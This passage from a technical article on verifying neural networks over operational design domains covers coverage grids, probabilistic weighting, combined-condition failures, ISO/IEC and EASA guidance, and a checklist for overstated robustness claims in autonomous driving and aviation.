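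A network's actual domain is also hard to determine. Finding it completely would require the correct answer for every possible image, so Dario and colleagues call the concept purely theoretical. The domain can also change whenever developers retrain the network, while the ODD in a contract or approval stays the same. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge the retraining problem and that a network's internal values are difficult to translate into terms safety engineers can use. They write that they are unsure how feasible their proposal is, and their short paper contains no experiments.

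They keep the human ODD as the first step of their process. The disagreement is about what to work on next, and verification can help both sides. A query over permitted fog uses the fog limits in the human description, and each valid counterexample shows a gap in the network's actual domain. If the network misses lorries in thin haze, for example, the developer could add a radar, which is a better remedy than an ODD that excludes thin haze but permits dense haze.

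### Attempts to find it

Several later works attempt parts of what Ryan and McDermid propose. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) presents an algorithm that takes a set of images, an ODD description and the network's results, and returns groups of images on which the network makes unusually many errors. Because the ODD's terms define the groups, developers know what further data to collect.

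*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adjusts the limits of an automated parking system's ODD based on the system's behaviour in simulation. It uses decision trees, which learn a series of yes-or-no rules from examples. The published rules need checking by hand. Under the same conditions for lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule rejects all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little or no rain. A car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather matches both rules. In heavier rain at that speed, the rules accept visibility up to 2,615 m and reject anything clearer, although better visibility should not count against the system.

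*What Did I Learn?* (2025) applies the idea to networks that plan a car's path. It represents driving scenes as graphs of objects and their relationships, and uses these graphs to estimate whether the planner had enough training for the current situation. The estimate only covers the amount of training, so the planner could still fail in a situation it has met often.

*Prophecy* (2025) comes closest to examining the network itself. It fits decision trees to neuron activations and extracts rules that it can test on further data. These rules can reveal a gap that no ODD term describes, but because they are conditions on neurons, an engineer still has to work out what the images that satisfy them have in common. Methods that start from ODD terms avoid this step, but they cannot find a gap along a dimension that nobody listed.

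## Covering the domain and wording the claim

A verifier proves a property over one input region at a time, such as all permitted levels of fog in one base scene. A claim about an ODD has to combine many such results, and it can easily sound as if it covers more than they do.

### From test images to every image

Robustness results usually show that, for each of N test images, every input within ε of that image satisfies P. The developer wants to claim that every input in the image set X satisfies P. This follows only if the ε-balls around the N test images together contain all of X.

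In practice, verification queries fall far short of covering the domain. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a contest benchmark with one classifier and 100 images, each with its own radius, and they cap the combined time limits for a benchmark at six hours. A tool that solves all 100 queries has proved results only for the small box around each image.

For the two-pixel camera viewing two white posts in smoke, 15 balls of radius 8/255 cover the whole curve of possible images. If the paint is unknown, the images fill most of a square, and covering them takes more than 200 balls. Each further pixel that varies independently multiplies the number by about 16, so 100 such pixels would need about 10^120 balls.

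Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (24029-2, 2023), which covers formal methods, calls such results local and warns that they do not extend to other samples in the dataset. A global property covers all possible inputs, and is easier to specify when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are pixels.

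Random sampling supports a claim between the two. If a developer draws 300 images at random from driving inside the ODD and the verifier's proof succeeds for the ball around each, then with 95% confidence it would also succeed for at least 99% of images drawn the same way. At 20 images a second, the remaining 1% could still amount to 720 images per hour of driving. The calculation also requires the images to be independent, and consecutive frames from one drive are not.

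A fog query has the same logical limit. Suppose the verifier proves that the network brakes for a grey car in front of dark trees in all permitted fog. That proof does not show that it also brakes for a white van in front of a pale noise barrier, where fog leaves much less contrast.

### Dividing the domain into cells

To measure how much of an ODD their evidence reaches, developers can cut the range of each parameter into bins and count the combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for aviation with five steps:

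1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation, and check that the grouping hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether physics or only statistics connects them.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to danger.
4. Cut the remaining parameters into bins, with finer bins where a parameter has more influence on safety (its criticality).
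5. Check that every remaining combination contains at least one executed test, and turn the empty ones into new tests.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Its ODD has five parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
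| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The number of combinations falls from 55,296,000 to 192,000. Two constraints then reduce it to 76,416. The first uses the maximum vertical rate of about 53 ft per second. With ten seconds left, the aircraft can come within 100 ft of each other vertically only if their altitudes now differ by at most 633 ft. The second removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

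A large dataset can leave most of a domain empty, even one with only three parameters. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier work. These filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations that existed before the constraints were applied (3.4%), and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained afterwards (2.6%). The constraints had therefore removed over two thirds of the filled combinations.

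The paper states that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this holds only for the scenarios in the study. Most of the reduction came from the two parameters with a single bin, one of which is the other aircraft's vertical rate. The other aircraft flew level in those scenarios, while the ODD lists rates of up to 3,200 ft/min in both directions, so filling all 76,416 combinations would not cover the ODD. The second constraint is also open to doubt, because an aircraft that is below the other one and descending is safe only while it keeps descending, and a faulty network could output an instruction to climb.

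The case study used equal bins and no grouping, so the criticality step still lacks a demonstration. A single test is also enough to count a cell as covered. As Stefani and colleagues write, such coverage shows that someone tested the region, but not that the network behaves correctly throughout it. A verifier can close this gap by proving the property for every input in the cell.

The method counts combinations because tests can cover every bin of each parameter and still miss most combinations. Suppose fog and sun elevation have ten bins each, and a developer runs ten tests, moving both up one bin each time. Every fog bin and every sun bin then contains a test, but 90 of the 100 combinations are empty.

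### The price of a full grid

For the braking network, five parameters might be the fog's extinction coefficient β, the airlight, the exposure, and the distance and sideways position of the car ahead. Dividing each parameter's range into ten steps gives 100,000 cells per base scene. At about 0.1 GPU-hour per cell, the average on the greyscale braking benchmark, one base scene would take some 10,000 GPU-hours, or about 14 months on a single GPU. The 36 combinations of sun and cloud would take 360,000 GPU-hours, and a sixth parameter would multiply that total by ten.

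These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The benchmark's cells covered several seconds of driving, which is harder to verify than a single image, but its images had only 32 by 32 pixels. An engineer can also reduce the computation by starting with large cells and splitting only those in which the proof fails. This saves the least in dense fog or at long distances, where the network is closer to a wrong answer and the proof matters most.

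### Weighting by how often conditions occur

A grid gives a cell of dense fog the same weight as a cell of clear air. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that tests of a neural network must instead reflect how often each condition occurs, because their results have only statistical meaning.

For example, suppose a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats to every three dogs, the true accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their cat and dog results by that ratio.

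Wiesbrock's model therefore divides the ODD into classes and gives each class a probability. There are too many combinations of conditions to assign every probability by hand, so the modeller enters only how often each condition occurs on its own and how conditions depend on each other. For example, snow does not fall in warm weather, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday. An algorithm then finds joint probabilities that preserve the individual frequencies and follow the dependencies as closely as possible.

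The model also gives a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose a developer wants to show that a network fails in at most one case in 1,000, and expects the true rate to be half that. With a 5% risk of each kind of wrong conclusion, Wiesbrock's formula requires about 31,500 randomly drawn tests. For a limit of one failure in a million, it requires about 31.5 million tests.

The case study models a railway line, with weather, signals, road crossings, a train and two cars. A track consists of three to seven sections, which tend to be longer and straighter on high-speed lines. The study shows that an engineer can build such a model and sample scenes from it. It reports no failure rates for a real network, and Wiesbrock says the next step is a thorough trial on one.

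A network's average failure rate can meet a limit even when its rate for one group exceeds it. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people far less often than that and dark-skinned people at twice the limit, so the average roughly meets the requirement. Applying the limit to each group separately solves this problem. The same applies to weather. If dense fog makes up 1% of driving and the network fails in a tenth of it, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

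A proof covers rare and common inputs alike, so it doesn't depend on their frequencies. The frequencies matter when some cells remain unproved. A developer who has proved 95% of the cells should also state how much driving takes place in the other 5%, which could be a few minutes a year or most winter mornings.

### Verifying attributes one at a time

Separate proofs are much cheaper. Five parameters with ten steps each need only 50 cells if each proof varies one parameter and keeps the other four at their values in the base scene. The results can then be combined in a few situations:

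- One attribute does not reach the network, as with satellite positioning.
- The ODD excludes the combination, as with rain and a speed of 70 km/h.
- One variable already includes both effects, as β does for fog and the haze from rain.
- The effects on the network's output add up, and the developer has reserved enough margin for the sum.

Proving a property separately for fog and for low sun does not prove it for both together. Suppose the braking score for a clear scene is 0.9 and must stay above 0.5. Fog lowers it by up to 0.25 and low sun by up to 0.2. Both separate proofs succeed, with lowest scores of 0.65 and 0.7, but fog and low sun together can lower the score to 0.45. In a neural network, the combined effect can also be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

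Fog and low sun are a likely combination. A dark car of brightness 0.2 in front of asphalt of brightness 0.4 differs from it by 51 brightness steps. At 50 m, the densest permitted fog reduces this difference to 19 steps. Low sun on a dusty windscreen, with a veil that replaces half the light, reduces it to 26, and the two together reduce it to 9. A network that needs a difference of 15 steps to detect the car would pass separate proofs for fog and low sun but miss the car when both occur.

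Fog and low sun occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If fog occurs 2% of the time and low sun 30%, independence would put them together 0.6% of the time. If three quarters of the fog comes with low sun, the figure is 1.5%.

A quick first check is to test the extremes. Kaakai and colleagues require correct behaviour at the feasible corners of an ODD, where all parameters take extreme values together. This excludes corners outside the intended function, such as 2.5 mm/h of rain at 70 km/h in the sample ODD. Five ranges have at most 32 corners, so there are few cases to test. However, a network can pass at every corner and still fail between them, like the one that failed on a lorry only in thin haze.

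Verifying all pairs of parameters is a compromise. Five parameters form ten pairs with 100 cells each, so a base scene needs 1,000 cells, or about 100 GPU-hours. This would find the problem with fog and low sun if both are among the parameters, but not a problem that requires three conditions at once.

### What ISO/IEC and EASA ask

The first edition of ISO/IEC 24029-2, from August 2023 and still listed by ISO/IEC as the published version, defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". For a camera, this definition implicitly relies on the sensor map, because nothing else can connect the attributes to the inputs.

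The standard requires clearly defined attributes and recommends bounding them in the robustness specification. The attributes should also let a developer generate a new instance from an existing one, as the fog formula does with a base scene. A face recognition example specifies faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face typically visible.

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes. For this criterion, ISO/IEC requires the developer to state the input range, the output range and the expected property. The property must hold throughout the domain, not only for examples such as the validation data. Proofs around 100 test images therefore do not establish stability over an ODD. Two networks can be compared only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and objective.

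In aviation, the main guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Issue 02 of its concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, though EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance. EASA asks developers to collect data in accordance with the ODD and to check that the data are complete and representative. One suggested method is to divide the space of operating parameters into hypercubes (many-dimensional cubes) and count the data points in each. EASA also acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible image background.

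These objectives concern data, so a developer can meet them without proving anything about the inputs between the data points. They also don't prescribe a method. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its neural network. Stefani and colleagues also found no standard method for showing that an ODD is completely covered.

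EASA is preparing formal rules. It published a draft, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the consultation was to last three months and was the first step of a longer rulemaking task. In September 2026, the agency was still moving towards requirements for specific domains, as Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports.

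### The sample ODD assembled

The table collects the decisions for the sample ODD, with new rows for road surface and grip. The proof uses 36 combinations of sun and cloud on one stretch of road. Each combination has six scenes with a stationary car 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 m ahead, and one scene with an empty road. The empty scenes are necessary because a network that always brakes would pass all the others.

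| Line | Constraint | Model in the proof | Assumption | Remaining evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | motorway closed to pedestrians | none | map and position are correct | tests of the map check |
| Lane width | 3.7 to 5 m | one width, from the base scenes | scene measurements are correct | tests at other widths |
| Curvature | −0.002 to 0.002 per metre | one value, from the base scenes | scene measurements are correct | tests on bends |
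| Visibility, whatever the cause | β from 0 to 0.02 per metre | fog formula, airlight 0.6 to 0.9 | even fog, correct depths | photographs in measured fog |
| Rain | below 2.5 mm/h | haze only, through β | rain sensor's error is known | tests with streaks, spray and drops on the glass |
| Road surface | wet or dry, no standing water | dry base scenes | road sensor detects standing water | tests on wet roads |
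| Sun elevation | 10° to 60° | 36 light conditions, half to twice the exposure | no saturated pixels in the base scenes | tests with other shadows and glare |
| Positioning | available | none | receiver reports a lost signal | receiver tests |
| Grip | at least 0.4 | none | road operator reports ice | tests of the road sensor |
| Own speed | up to 70 km/h, 40 in rain | none | brakes respond within 0.6 s | track tests |
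| Traffic density | at most 20 vehicles per km of lane | one stationary car, or none | object scenes match real cars | tests with several and moving vehicles |
| Pedestrians | none in the input region | none | none | track tests and recorded data |

The grip and speed lines belong together because stopping distance depends on both. With a grip of 0.4, a car needs 48 m to stop from 70 km/h. If the network brakes at 60 m, that leaves 12 m, or 0.6 seconds at that speed, for delays.

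There are 252 base scenes in total. Each has three varying parameters (β, airlight and exposure), so ten steps each give 252,000 cells, or about 25,000 GPU-hours at the earlier rate. Suppose the verifier succeeds in every cell, with an allowance of two brightness steps for each pixel. The developer can then make this claim:

> We computed fog for the 252 listed base scenes with an extinction coefficient from 0 to 0.02 per metre and an airlight from 0.6 to 0.9, at exposures from half to twice the original. For every resulting image, and every image that differs from one of them by at most 2 of 256 brightness steps at each pixel, this version of the network gives a braking score above 0.5 if the scene contains the stationary car and at most 0.5 if the road is empty. The result covers only camera images in this set.

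The condition in the last sentence is hard to meet because a 5 m error in a car's depth is enough to exceed the allowance. If photographs taken in measured fog exceed it, the developer has to either enlarge the allowance and repeat the proof, or present the result as applying only to computed images. In the second case, evidence about the camera has to come from tests.

The claim also does not cover a car 35 m ahead or a different road. It could be shortened to "Verified for fog visibility down to 150 m" only if the words "in 252 computed scenes" were included, and "Verified within its ODD" would be false.

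### A reviewer's checklist

These phrases often promise more than the evidence supports:

| Wording | What to check |
|---|---|
| "Robust over the ODD" | Does the proof cover ranges of world variables, or small balls around test images? How many images, and what radius? |
| "98% verified" | Is this a share of images, cells or driving time? Does the total include queries that timed out and images the network got wrong from the start? |
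| "No counterexample found" | Did a verifier complete a proof, or did a search end without a result? |
| "Complete ODD coverage" | Does each cell have a proof or a single test? Which parameters had only one bin? |
| "Robust to fog, rain and low sun" | Did the conditions vary together or one at a time? |
| "Verified in fog down to 150 m" | Did the model use the depth of each object? How many scenes did it cover? |
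| "Verified in rain up to 2.5 mm/h" | Which effects of rain did the model include, and over what time did it average the rate? |
| "Holds with or without positioning" | Could the attribute have changed the image at all? |
| "Verified on realistic images" | How far do the generated images differ from the camera's, at the worst pixel and in the network's output? |
| "Fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases" | Do the tests match the frequency of real conditions? What is the rate in the worst condition? |
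| "Meets ISO/IEC 24029-2" | Does the report state the input domain, the output range and the property? |
| "The verified network" | Has anyone retrained the network, or changed the camera or its exposure settings, since the proof? |
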